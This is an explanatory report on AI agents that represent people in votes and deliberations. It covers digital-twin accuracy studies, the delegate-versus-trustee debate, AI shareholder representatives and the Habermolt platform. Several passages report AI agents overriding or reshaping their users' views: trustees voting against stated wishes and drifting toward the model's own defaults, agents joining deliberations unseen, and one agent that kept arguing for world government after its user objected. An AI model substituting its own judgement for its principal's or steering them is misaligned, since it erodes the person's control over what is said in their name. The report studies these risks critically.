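The extra answers did help the twins distinguish between people. Across participants, the correlation between human and twin answers averaged 0.20 for the full twins and 0.15 for the demographic ones (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can rise without accuracy improving. If two people with similar demographics would answer 2 and 4, demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. The full twins put the two people in the right order, but each answer is still off by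 one. The order may be enough for a company that wants to know which customer is keener, but a delegate has to state one person's position, and in this example the full twins are no closer to it than the demographic ones.

Personal data helped much more in Park's study than in Peng's, apparently because it was closer to the questions being asked. Park's agents answered a broad attitude survey after a broad interview or after seeing the rest of that same survey. Peng's twins had to use data from personality tests and pricing exercises to answer questions on subjects those tests didn't cover. Even fine-tuning a model on the twin dataset did not beat ordinary prompting there. The failure on the economic games is also consistent with this explanation. Better models are probably not the main reason for the difference, since Peng and colleagues got no improvement over the older GPT-4.1 with GPT-5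 or Gemini 3 Pro, and Park's interview agents scored about the same with a 2024 model as with a 2026 one, though on a slightly different set of questions.

Polling shows a similar pattern for whole populations. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, simulated respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, a question pollsters ask constantly, but were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Both research groups have commercial interests. The survey company Verasight published the polling report, and Park and two co-authors founded Simile, which develops simulations of human behaviour. Park's study began before Simile existed, and the team revised it afterwards, but the revision is easier to trust because it includes the unflattering baseline and the poor results on the games.

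A delegate's score on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another. An agent that has interviewed the tenant about rent might predict her views on rent very well, but predict her views on roofs no better than a guess based on a stereotype.

### The answers that set a person apart

An average also doesn't show which answers an agent gets wrong. Suppose the tenant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and agrees with most renters like her on 80 of them. An agent that always gives the majority's answer will get those 80 right and the other 20 wrong. A second agent might also get 80 right but spread its mistakes evenly, and so get 16 of those 20 right. If other renters are at the meeting, the committee will probably hear the majority's view anyway, so her delegate is most useful on the 20 questions where her view is different.

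Current agents are more prone to the first kind of error. Peng and colleagues found that full twins answered more like a model with no personal information than like the people they were meant to copy, and most like the demographic personas. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

Park and colleagues found the same problem with demographic personas, which agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. Adding both the interview and the survey lowered agreement with the generic simulation to 64% and raised agreement with the person to 73%. This is the best evidence so far that an agent can predict an individual's answers rather than those of a general type, at least on questions similar to the ones it has data about.

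Even the agents built from both an interview and a survey matched people's views to their politics more neatly than real people do. In the revised study, the average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 for the participants themselves, 0.57 for the demographic personas, and 0.38 for the agents that combined interview and survey. These agents tend to miss exceptions, such as a tenant who votes for the left but dislikes rent control.

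The errors can also be biased in the same direction. In Peng's studies, the digital twins were more trusting of other people than the humans they modeled, more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and more comfortable with algorithms in hiring. If five tenants sent delegates with biases like these, the errors would not cancel out, and the committee would see what looked like five people agreeing independently.

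### Whose answers models predict worst

All six models in the Brazilian study predicted left-leaning participants better than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education better than people without. The gaps remained after the researchers balanced the numbers in each group, so the make-up of the training sample doesn't fully explain them. Peng and colleagues also found that twins were more accurate for richer and better-educated Americans, and for political moderates. According to Pew Research Center's summary of the research, AI estimates of public opinion stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate disagreement.

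It is less clear than it seemed in 2024 that richer information closes the gaps in accuracy between groups. Park and colleagues originally reported that interviews narrowed the racial and ideological gaps. In their revision, interviews alone made no significant difference to the ideological gap, and the racial gap was 1.8 percentage points wider with interviews than with demographic details. Combining interviews with surveys narrowed the educational gap from 6.9 points to 2.7 and the ideological gap from 7.9 to 5.2, though accuracy by religious attendance became slightly more uneven. People of different ideologies also differ by 5.2 points in how consistently they repeat their own answers.

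These comparisons leave out many of the people who might most want a delegate. Only 2.3% of Park's participants had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%, and everyone took part online and in English. Gudiño-Rosero raises a similar concern about remote, offline indigenous communities, who contribute little to the text that models learn from. An agent for someone from such a community would start with less accurate assumptions about them, and fewer people have tested how much an interview would correct these.

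### Reasons as well as answers

A delegate in a discussion also needs some understanding of why its principal holds a view, because it will have to respond to proposals nobody asked her about. If the tenant opposes the rent increase because she thinks the landlord neglects the building, an offer of a new roof might change her mind, but it won't if her reason is that she can't afford the increase.

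In *An Emergent Understanding of Human-AI Collaboration in Deliberation* (2025), Kreia Umbelino and Veri examined this link between reasons and conclusions. They had 54 models complete surveys from 24 citizens' assemblies and similar events, and compared the models' answers with those of 526 participants. They scored the results with the Deliberative Reason Index, which compares agreement on considerations with agreement on policies. In the version of the formula that Flechtner gives, the score is 1 minus twice the difference between the two correlations, so two people whose answers correlate at 0.6 on considerations and 0.2 on policies would score 0.2. Two people who disagreed equally about both would score the maximum of 1.

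The human participants averaged 0.34 and the models 0.18, and people did better in 19 of the 24 cases. But the models varied widely. People consistently outperformed 23 of the 54 models, and the other 31 did about as well as people. Larger and newer models did not reliably do better, nor did those designed to reason at length before answering.

Flechtner takes this as evidence against using models to represent absent people, since a representative should weigh considerations as the people it speaks for would. The study supports a narrower conclusion, because Kreia Umbelino and Veri gave the models no information about any participant and no record of the discussions, whereas the participants had just deliberated. Their result therefore shows how models answer without that information, and a delegate given a good interview with the person might do better. But the interviews contained nothing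 relevant to half the questions in Park's survey, and on such questions a delegate would have to rely on the model's default assumptions.

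## Should a delegate follow stated wishes or long-term interests?

An agent that correctly predicted all of the tenant's answers could still serve her badly. She may be mistaken about how much a new roof would save her, or she may be thinking about this month's bills rather than the next ten years. Under the delegate standard, her agent should still vote as she wishes, while under the trustee standard it should vote for whatever serves her interests, even when she has asked for the opposite.

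### Burke and the voters of Bristol

Edmund Burke gave the classic statement of the trustee standard in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, after the city elected him to Parliament on 3 November 1774. A colleague had told the voters that his will ought to give way to theirs, but Burke would not go that far. He said that a member should give voters' wishes great weight and put their interests before his own, but should not sacrifice his judgement to their opinion. He conceded that the voters' will should prevail if politics were only a matter of will. But he thought it was a matter of reason, and he asked what sort of reason it was "in which the determination precedes the discussion". Voters 300 miles away would be deciding without having heard the arguments, as the tenant would be if she fixed her agent's vote on the roof in advance.

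Burke's argument fits software less well in other respects. His trustee served the nation, and he told Bristol that its member should oppose the city if the city's interests clashed with everyone else's. The AI trustees that researchers have tested each look after one person. Andrew Rehfeld, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, thinks the old debate treats three separate questions as one: whose good a representative aims at, whose judgement they rely on, and how much they respond to the threat of punishment. Burke did face punishment. According to an introduction to his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, his votes annoyed the city so much that he could not win there in 1780, and he withdrew and took a safe seat from his patron. *The Concept of Representation*, from The Great Thinkers, explains that he also believed a "natural aristocracy" was fit to discover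 what was best for the country. Anyone who wants a language model as a trustee has to show that its judgement deserves similar confidence.

Pitkin thought both sides were right, because a representative who only relays wishes is not really acting, and one who ignores them is not representing anybody. She gives the example of Jones, who is bad with figures and sends someone to a financial conference in his place. Jones would panic and probably choose wrongly if he went himself, but his representative has no duty to do the same. She requires a representative to promote the principal's interest in such a way that the principal "does not object to what is done in his name".

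Politicians are also reluctant to choose. Andeweg and Thomassen (2005), in *Modes of Political Representation*, report that Dutch members of parliament were asked whether they should follow their own judgement or the views of their party's voters, which one member called "a silly question". In 1972, 71% chose their own judgement. By 2001 that had fallen to 40%, and another 40% answered that it depends.

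### What speaks for each

A great advantage of the delegate standard is that the tenant can check whether her agent followed it, because she knows what she told the agent. Nobody can look up her interests, and according to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, even Pitkin never adequately explains how to identify them. The tenant will also have to live with the result, which gives her some right to make her own mistakes. And if her neighbours hear what she thinks, they can try to change her mind, a chance they lose if her agent quietly votes for what it thinks is good for her.

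But instructions given in advance work only under demanding conditions. Andeweg and Thomassen point out that voters need stable preferences and that the agenda has to be predictable. The second condition failed in the roof case, because nobody had foreseen the issue.

The trustee standard makes most sense when a principal appointed an agent because she had no time to study the question. If the agent has read a surveyor's report that she hasn't, voting on her first guess ignores what it has learned, and she might well be annoyed to find out. *From Delegates to Trustees* also connects the choice to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. An agent that only repeats its principal's opinions could serve her badly in the same way.

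### A tax the tenant opposes

To test a trustee, the researchers behind *From Delegates to Trustees* had to turn "her interests" into numbers. They gave a model a person's biography and a proposal, and asked it to score how good a yes and a no would be for that person, from 0 to 100, in the short term and in the long term. A formula then combined the scores:

U = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

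Here α is the weight on the short term, and the vote goes to whichever option has the higher U. A second version added up scores for six consecutive five-year periods, multiplying each period's score by α one more time than the previous period's. In that version, a higher α gives more weight to the future. At α = 1 all thirty years count equally, and at α = 0.5 the last five years count 1/32 as much as the first five.

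Suppose the city proposes a tax of £15 a month on every household to insulate old blocks of flats. The tenant has told her agent that she opposes it. The model reckons that the tax will hurt at first but that lower heating bills will more than repay her. It scores the tax at 35 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and no tax at 60 and 45. With the first formula, the results are:

| Weight on the short term (α) | Tax | No tax | Trustee's vote | Delegate's vote |
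|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 71 | 48 | For | Against |
| 0.5 | 57.5 | 52.5 | For | Against |
| 0.8 | 44 | 57 | Against | Against |

The delegate standard requires the agent to vote against the tax in every row and to argue her case in a discussion. The trustee standard requires a vote in favour until α reaches about 0.58, so her vote depends on a number that somebody else may have picked. It also depends on the model's guess about her heating bills. If the long-term score for the tax were 60 instead of 80, the middle row would change to a vote against. In a similar case from the paper, the profile of a Republican manager caring for elderly parents got 55 and 70 for universal healthcare and 75 and 50 for going without it, and her vote flips at exactly α = 0.5.

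The tenant's reasons for opposing the tax also matter. If she doubts that insulation saves money, the model's prediction may be more accurate than hers. If she can't afford £15 this winter, that is a reason for a high α. But if she thinks landlords should pay for their own buildings, a calculation of her heating bills doesn't address her objection. A trustee could count that conviction as part of her welfare, but only if the model included it in the score.

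### How the models voted

The researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans: 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. Four models, all now old, then voted on 15 policies on each person's behalf. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. Ten policies were contested, such as raising the minimum wage, regulating abortion more strictly and increasing immigration. Experts largely agree on the other five, which were limiting carbon emissions, allowing genetically modified food, keeping tariffs low, fluoridating water and requiring vaccination for school. Each policy also appeared in reversed form, so a consistent voter would have to say yes to one version and no to the other.

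For the delegate standard, the models predicted how each person would vote. For the trustee standard, they produced the scores described above. The researchers also asked each model for its own view, without giving it a biography, and called this view its default.

On the contested policies, a trustee that gave most weight to the long term agreed with the model's default more often than the delegate did. Agreement rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet, 65% to 78% for Claude Haiku, 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and 62% to 73% for GPT-4o mini. Support for more immigration averaged 59% under the delegate standard, roughly in line with a divided public, and 92% under the trustee standard. The defaults leaned liberal, so agreement rose most for Republican profiles, from 19% to 62%. It rose from 78% to 81% for independents and fell from 92% to 86% for Democrats. For people earning under $50,000, it rose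 from 54% to 76%.

If agreement with experts is the measure, the trustees did better on questions where experts agree. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and Republican profiles' agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87% across the five issues. The paper presents this as a trade-off, with better-informed votes on settled questions and more bias on open ones.

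The evidence for the first half of that trade-off is weaker than it looks, because the models' default views matched the experts' on almost every item. On those items, a trustee that had learned from the evidence would have voted the same way as one that had drifted towards its default. A convincing test would need issues on which the experts and the model disagree.

A move towards the default is not necessarily bias. One profile, Margaret, is a staunch Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a state pension for everyone over 65, but as her trustee it scored the pension at 85 and 90, against 50 and 40 for no pension. She would probably be better off with the pension. The researchers asked for the default in terms of what benefits society and for the trustee's scores in terms of what benefits the person. The two could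 still agree without bias, because many of the policies would give people on low incomes something they would be glad to have. However, the scores do not seem to reflect Margaret's belief in self-reliance, which was the whole basis of her predicted vote.

Some of the shift towards the models' own defaults comes from unreliable scoring. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini voted for raising tariffs 97% of the time and for keeping them low 100% of the time. On the contested policies as originally worded, its agreement with its own default rose from 63% to 94%, but on the reversed wordings it fell to 51%, so it was largely voting yes regardless of the wording. Claude Sonnet's agreement rose on both wordings, so its shift is harder to dismiss as unreliable scoring.

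No real person took part, so nobody knows whether the delegate votes were accurate or whether anyone would have approved of the trustees' decisions. The researchers also worry about scale. Burke was one member of Parliament among hundreds, each with his own judgement. If millions of people had trustees running on the same model, they would all depend on the judgement of one company's product.

### Votes that shareholders never cast

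Company meetings may be a more realistic place to try this than a legislature. Many people own shares through mutual funds, which pool investors' money, and the fund's manager usually votes the shares. The manager knows little about what the investors want, and investors with tiny stakes have little reason to study hundreds of proposals a year. Managers often rely on proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote. In the speech *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Daly (2026), an official of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, complains that a few such firms can influence companies without owning any shares.

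Some funds now let investors choose a voting policy, an arrangement called pass-through voting. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) note in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* that only 2% of eligible investors joined the pilot run by Vanguard, a large fund company. They also note that the policies come as bundles, so an investor who supports climate proposals except in her own industry has no policy to pick. Another idea is for an assembly of about 150 randomly chosen investors to deliberate and write guidelines for the manager, but this would leave out everyone else.

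Fulay and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *From Delegates to Trustees*, propose an AI representative for each investor. When an investor joins the fund, and from time to time afterward, the representative would ask multiple-choice and open questions about their background and views on likely topics. For each proposal, a model would estimate the probability that the investor would support it. The fund would weight each estimate by the investor's share of the money, add up the results, and either split its votes in that proportion or cast them all with the majority.

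Suppose three investors hold 60%, 30% and 10% of a fund, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.9 and 0.9 of supporting a proposal. The weighted total is 63% in favour. If the fund first rounds each probability to a yes or a no, the largest investor counts as a no and support drops to 40%. A fund that votes with the majority would therefore support the proposal without rounding and oppose it with rounding. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether to round.

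They call these representatives delegates, but they also hope the models will eventually predict how an investor would vote with far more time and knowledge. This third standard is somewhere between the other two, since it keeps the investor's values and changes only what she knows. It is also much harder to test. A fund can compare predicted votes with real ones, but it has no record of how she would have voted after a month of study. The proposal is to show her the reasoned result and let her accept or reject it, but nobody has run a pilot yet.

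Pass-through voting has grown quickly. Vanguard (2026) reports that participation rose from 82,000 investors in 2025 to 507,000 in 2026. Those investors hold $151 billion, under 4% of the roughly $4 trillion the programme covers, and they still choose among five ready-made policies. According to Almazora (2026), in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, the SEC said in December 2026 that investment advisers may pass votes through, copy the proportions of other shareholders' votes, or agree with clients not to vote at all. The SEC's description allows pass-through voting to be based on investors' stated preferences as well as on a menu, which seems to leave room for software that collects those preferences.

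### Reporting the conflict and asking

The obvious compromise is for the tenant's agent to tell her that it thinks the insulation tax would benefit her, explain why, and ask what to do. This satisfies Pitkin's condition, because she can object before the vote. It also resembles a rule in the law of agency. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that bargain on people's behalf, puts that rule in a form a program can check, in which the agent may take binding steps only within its authority and must ask before going further. Users seem to want something similar. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people judge how much work an AI should do separately from who should make the important decisions, and it suggests letting users set points at which the agent needs their approval.

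But asking can influence the answer. Research reviewed in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that suggestions from an AI can shift the opinions people express even when they keep the final say. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which tends to go to whoever controls the information. If the tenant reads only the agent's case for the tax, she keeps her formal authority but may lose much of her real authority.

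The pressure would also fall unevenly. On contested policies, Republican profiles' agreement with the models' defaults rose by 43 percentage points, so the two standards must have disagreed on at least 43% of those profiles' votes. For Democrats the minimum is 6%. An agent built on those models would probably suggest to Republicans far more often than to Democrats that they were wrong about their own interests, and would usually urge them towards the model's view. It would help if the agent sent the best case for the tenant's position along with the case against it, and said how certain its estimates are.

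She has an agent to save time, so if it asks her questions too often, she will stop reading them. But if she comes to trust it completely, she may stop trying to understand the issues, a risk Gudiño-Rosero calls political deskilling. She could have it ask only about large sums or subjects she cares about. She could also let it use its own judgment, as a trustee would, on some matters, such as which roofing material to support, and have it follow her instructions on others.

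If she hasn't answered by the time voting closes, her last stated wish seems the better fallback, since she can at least recognise it as hers. An agent that took silence as permission to use its own judgment would become a trustee whenever she was busy. *Votiverse* (2026) proposes a voting platform where people can delegate their votes to one another. As a safeguard, a direct vote always replaces the delegate's, and the voter doesn't have to cancel the delegation first. If the same rule applied to software agents, the tenant could vote on the tax herself and leave the roof to the agent.

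## What happened when agents deliberated for users of a public platform?

A tenant who votes on a tax herself but leaves decisions about the roof to her agent still has to come back before voting closes. Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate for people who are busy elsewhere, offers some evidence of how often people come back. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built it during a research fellowship in 2026. By late May, when Low and colleagues reported on it, 159 agents had posted 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations.

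Low and colleagues describe Habermolt as a public research experiment that looks like a meme site on purpose. Nobody had to act on its results, and its users chose to join, so they aren't a sample of any wider public. But they could read and change what their agents had posted in their names, unlike the participants in Jarrett's experiment, who never saw the critiques that agents wrote for them.

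### From interview to opinion

A new user begins by chatting with the agent. Its instructions tell it to keep the conversation casual, write short messages, and ask one question at a time. When the user mentions something that seems to matter, the agent adds a note to its memory, a plain text document that it uses in every later deliberation. Users can also connect an agent they run themselves in a separate program called OpenClaw. These agents may use a different model or store their notes differently.

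The conversation can change a user's views when it should only record them. Low and Duys give the example of a deliberation on banning social media for under-15s. A parent will lean towards a ban after talking about children's mental health online, but against it after being asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The agent also chooses what to write down. If the tenant says she would pay more for a dry building and the agent notes only that she would pay more, every later opinion will be based on that incomplete note.

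Most of the activity happens without the user. Each user sets how often the agent checks for new deliberations, and the site calls each check a heartbeat. At each heartbeat, the agent reads the open deliberations and joins those where it judges its memory good enough to represent the user, who may not know that it has joined. Users can also send their agent to a particular deliberation, in which case it interviews them about the topic before writing anything.

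The agent writes its opinion from the memory alone, in two to four sentences. The instructions require a clear position in the first sentence and the user's strongest reason in the second, and they forbid presenting both sides or using "however" and other hedges. If the memory gives no clear signal, the agent should say that it has no clear position. An agent that knew the tenant's views on rent but not on roofs could therefore avoid guessing by staying out of the roof discussion or by admitting that it didn't know.

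### Nine agents and three statements

Any agent can read all the opinions and propose a statement of one to three sentences that the group might agree on. Every agent then ranks all the proposed statements by how well they fit its user's values, and the site uses the rankings to pick a winner. On Habermolt the agents both write and rank the statements, whereas in the Habermas Machine a central model writes them.

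The site uses the Schulze method, which can find a winner even when majorities contradict one another. Suppose nine agents rank three statements as follows.

| Number of agents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

The method first compares the statements in pairs. A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so no statement beats both of the others.

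To break the circle, the method also counts indirect wins. A beats B and B beats C, which gives A a path to C. A path is only as strong as its weakest step, and the steps here have 6 and 7 votes, so this path has a strength of 6. C's strongest path back to A is its direct win, which has a strength of 5 because five of the nine agents prefer C to A. A therefore finishes ahead of C. A also finishes ahead of B and wins overall, because its direct win over B has a strength of 6 and B's path back through C has a strength of only 5.

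Schulze (2018) argues in *The Schulze Method of Voting* that a good method should keep down the number of "overruled" voters. Choosing A overrules the fewest agents, the five that prefer C. Choosing B would overrule the six that prefer A, and choosing C would overrule the seven that prefer B.

Schulze also proves that near-copies of a statement cannot change the result by splitting or multiplying its support. This matters on Habermolt, where language models write the statements and may well write the same one several times. But the method doesn't protect against duplicate voters. If someone who liked C sent in three more agents with the ranking C, A, B, then C would win. Low and Duys acknowledge that people could game their system this way, or by pushing an agent towards a more extreme position than their own.

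Statements can also arrive late, because deliberations have no rounds and people join at any time. The site inserts a new statement at the median rank of each existing ranking, recalculates the winner, and lets the agents move the statement up or down at later heartbeats. Low and colleagues call the median an unbiased starting position. But when there are few statements, this placement can decide the winner. Suppose a newly arrived agent proposes D. D could go in four places in each of the nine rankings, none exactly in the middle. If D goes just above each agent's second choice, it beats A by 5 to 4, B by 6 to 3 and C by 7 to 2, so it wins before any of the nine agents has considered it. If D goes just below the second choice, it loses to all three.

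A difference of one place matters much less in a long list, and agents can correct a bad initial placement at later heartbeats. But Low and colleagues found exactly one ranking per agent in every deliberation, which they cite as a sign of how little anyone revised. If the agents never reconsidered their rankings, some late statements stayed in places that no agent had chosen.

### Did the agents sound like their users?

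Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were to one another. They couldn't compare the agents' opinions with the users' own, because the absent users hadn't written any on these questions. If agents for quite different people write much the same thing, the model prior may be outweighing the information the agents have about their users.

The measure they used is cosine similarity. An embedding model, which is trained to place texts with related meanings near each other, turns each opinion into a long list of numbers. These numbers define a direction in a space with many dimensions, and the score depends on the angle between two opinions' directions. Two opinions with the same direction score 1, and unrelated texts usually score close to 0.

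| How the agent came to write the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| On its own, from memory | 0.745 | 766 |
| On its own, run by the user outside the site | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

The opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those they wrote after a topic interview. In the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 opinions in a deliberation began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". All but one of the agents in that deliberation had a substantial memory by Low and colleagues' definition, but the threshold was only 200 characters, or about two sentences.

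Agents with longer memories tended to write slightly less distinctive opinions. The correlation between the length of an agent's memory and the similarity of its opinion to the others was +0.15. Low and colleagues note that users with long profiles may be a narrower group. The result also fits with Park and colleagues' finding that deleting most of each interview had little effect on accuracy.

The gap between 0.745 and 0.649 is the study's best evidence that agents lose something when they speak for users without interviewing them first. But only 33 opinions followed an interview, and the users behind them had chosen both to take part and which deliberation to join. These users may have had stronger or more unusual views than others, or picked more divisive questions. A better test would compare what each agent wrote on the same question before and after interviewing its user.

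### What similarity scores miss

Answers to the same question tend to get high similarity scores whatever they say, so a score of 0.745 doesn't mean the agents agreed on three-quarters of the points. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using language models' answers to 50 open-ended prompts. Answers to different prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11. Answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as comparing time to a river or to a thief, had a median of 0.70 to 0.72. The Habermolt agents working from memory scored only a little higher. The comparison is rough, because Schaeffer's prompts were quite different from Habermolt's questions and scores also depend on the embedding model.

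The instructions probably raised the scores too. Every agent had to open with a clear claim and follow it with a reason, in a few sentences and without hedges. In a discussion of technical safety governance, "Technical safety governance is" is an obvious way to start, whether the next word is "urgent" or "premature". Thirty-six people writing for themselves would be very unlikely to choose the same four words, so the wording must have come largely from the model, though the positions may still have come from the users.

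Embedding models are also poor at telling agreement from disagreement. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested three of them on finding arguments for or against a given claim. In one test, 39.7% of the arguments returned by the strongest model, before any extra training, were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Two tenants who write about the roof in similar language, one for replacing it and one against, could therefore get a high similarity score. Tenants who want the same thing could also get a low score, because a topic interview may supply personal details that make their opinions look different.

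Low and colleagues also infer that the convergence seems to be common to language models in general, because the agents that users ran themselves presumably used a wider range of models, yet their opinions were just as alike. Earlier research supports this. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave the same open-ended prompts to many models and found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' answers. Schaeffer and colleagues object that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt, and that nobody collected human answers for comparison. They don't dismiss the finding entirely, since the answers in Jiang's study exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as answers with different ideas did.

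Habermolt lacks the same comparison. If a few dozen users had written their own opinions on technical safety governance, those opinions might have scored 0.5, which would suggest that the agents had understated real differences between users. They might also have scored 0.7, since people who sign up for the site could well agree about AI safety.

### Ten ways to write one statement

Low and Duys found the winning statements bland. They compare the process to a popularity contest in which statements win because nobody objects to them. To see whether another procedure would do better, Low and colleagues tried ten ways of producing a statement for each of ten deliberations.

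In three of the methods, one model read all the opinions and wrote a single statement, using prompts with different emphases. Two methods used the site's own statements and rankings. One applied the Schulze method, and the other a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each statement a strength based on how often it ranks above the others. In two more, a model wrote candidate statements and the agents ranked them. In the last three, each agent wrote a candidate based on its own user's view, and either the agents or a judge model chose among them.

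Two AI judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, then scored the results. To measure how representative a statement was, a judge read an agent's profile and opinion, then chose between that statement and one written by the simplest method, a single model given a standard prompt. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted only the cases where it chose the same statement both times. A score of 0.62 means the statement won 62% of those cases.

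The judges also rated how actionable each statement was, meaning how easily an official could turn it into policy, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the tenants' case, "everyone deserves a dry home" would score 1 and "the landlord should maintain the roof" would score 2. A statement that the landlord must replace the roof by 1 October and have a surveyor check it would score about 4.

| Method | Representative (GPT) | Representative (Claude) | Actionable (GPT) | Actionable (Claude) |
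|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, standard prompt | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| One model, told to be specific | 0.26 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| One model, told to take a strong position | 0.42 | 0.71 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Habermolt's own winner (Schulze) | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Habermolt's rankings, Bradley–Terry | 0.57 | 0.88 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Model writes varied candidates, agents rank | 0.24 | 0.36 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
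| Model writes strong candidates, agents rank | 0.14 | 0.23 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Agents write from own user's view, agents rank | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Same, judge picks most acceptable of top three | 0.23 | 0.42 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Same, judge picks easiest to disagree with | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Both judges found Habermolt's winning statements the most representative. Low and colleagues had expected problems from letting agents write the statements they would later vote on, since an agent might write to win instead of writing what its user believes. There is no sign of this in the scores, and separating writing from voting made the results worse. The two ways of counting the site's rankings scored about the same, so the voting rule seems to matter less than who writes the statements. Asking agents to start from their own user's view made the pool of candidate statements two to three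 times as diverse, but the statements chosen from it scored poorly.

Habermolt's winning statements were also vague, scoring 2.2 and 1.5 for actionability. The agents were told to propose something specific and to rank vague statements low, but neither instruction helped much. The most actionable statements came from a single model told to name who should do what and by when. Low and colleagues conclude that a designer has to trade actionability against common ground. A statement that stays close to what everybody shares tends to be general, and adding a deadline will lose some people's support.

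This is plausible, but the evidence depends heavily on which judge one trusts. With GPT-5.4 mini as judge, the specific statement beat the standard one only 26% of the time, so being specific lost it a lot of support. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, it won 87% of the time, close to Habermolt's 93%, and was far more actionable. On Claude's scores the trade-off nearly disappears, and most designers would choose the specific statement. Low and colleagues average the two judges in their main chart, which hides this disagreement.

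The researchers had already seen how sensitive such judges can be. In an earlier version of the test, GPT was the only judge and both GPT and Gemini wrote statements. The win rates changed a good deal depending on which model had written which statement, so the researchers had Gemini write all the new statements and added the second judge. Claude had also given 95% of statements a 2 on an earlier version of the actionability scale.

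No user said whether any of the statements represented them, and AI judges are a weak substitute. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared similar AI judgements with ratings from 4,500 people. Each person wrote an opinion on a public question and rated how well a summary of other people's opinions captured it. When language models read the same opinions and summaries, their ratings of representativeness correlated with people's at about 0.30 to 0.35, and no correlation on any measure exceeded 0.4. Only one person rated each item, and individual ratings are noisy, so even an excellent judge's correlation would have been well below 1. Newer models may also do better. But Jiang and colleagues found that AI judges track human ratings less well when people's preferences differ, and judging representation involves those cases.

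A judge on Habermolt also has access only to what the agent recorded about its user. If that memory is wrong about the tenant, a statement that fits it perfectly will score well and still misrepresent her.

### The users who could have corrected it

Habermolt relies on its users to catch errors of this kind. They can rewrite an opinion themselves, ask the agent to rewrite it, or withdraw it, and they can edit the memory, the rankings and any statement their agent proposed. The site recalculates the result after every change. Once a week, it also emails each user about one recent action, with a link to the page where they can change it. A model compares the agent's unreviewed actions with its memory and picks the one most likely to misrepresent the user. This check has the same weakness as the judges, because the model can't check an opinion about roofs against a memory that doesn't mention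 them.

Of the 91 users whose agents had posted an opinion on the site, only 8 (about 9%) ever revised one. A larger share of the opinions changed (18%), perhaps because a few users were very active or because agents can also update opinions themselves.

These figures don't show how often the agents were wrong. A user who changed nothing may have read the opinion and agreed with it, or may never have opened the email. Low and Duys suspect that people don't bother to check when the outcome won't affect them, and most outcomes on this site didn't affect users because it had no power over anything. A tenant whose rent depended on the result might be more careful. Until someone tests this with real stakes, the finding is a warning against relying on users to notice mistakes. Low and Duys go further and say that an agent whose user never returns stops representing that user and reflects the company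 that built its model.

In 12 exchanges, a few users told their agents what was wrong with an opinion. This sample is small, and it is far from typical because about half of the complaints followed a one-off email that pointed people to opinions likely to be wrong. Some opinions were too strong. One user changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure, and another changed "always expose" to "generally expose", with a narrow exception for national security. Other opinions left something out. One agent argued for proprietary models on safety grounds, but its user also wanted open-source models, released after a delay. Another user couldn't understand the expert prose and asked for something simpler.

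The instructions may have caused some of these errors. They banned hedges and two-sided arguments so that the agent would state the user's position instead of a bland summary. But many people qualify their positions, and an agent that has to leave out the qualifications will sound more decisive than its user. In a vote or a negotiation, that could matter more than sounding generic.

Asking the agent to fix an opinion didn't always work either. Nine of the 12 exchanges ended with a saved revision, and in two of those the user had added substantial text by hand. In one of the three that ended without a saved revision, the user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point in its new draft but still argued for a world government, and the user gave up.

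Most of the users' corrections reached the agent's memory, so its later opinions could take them into account. But the site had no way to distinguish an agent's misunderstanding from a user's change of mind. It also left the agent's earlier opinions in other deliberations unchanged, even when they contained the same mistake. Low and colleagues point out that this problem gets worse as an agent becomes more useful. If the tenant's agent had given the wrong view of the roof in a dozen discussions before she noticed, she would have to find and correct each of the others herself.

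## Do people accept an AI delegate, and which delegates gain influence?

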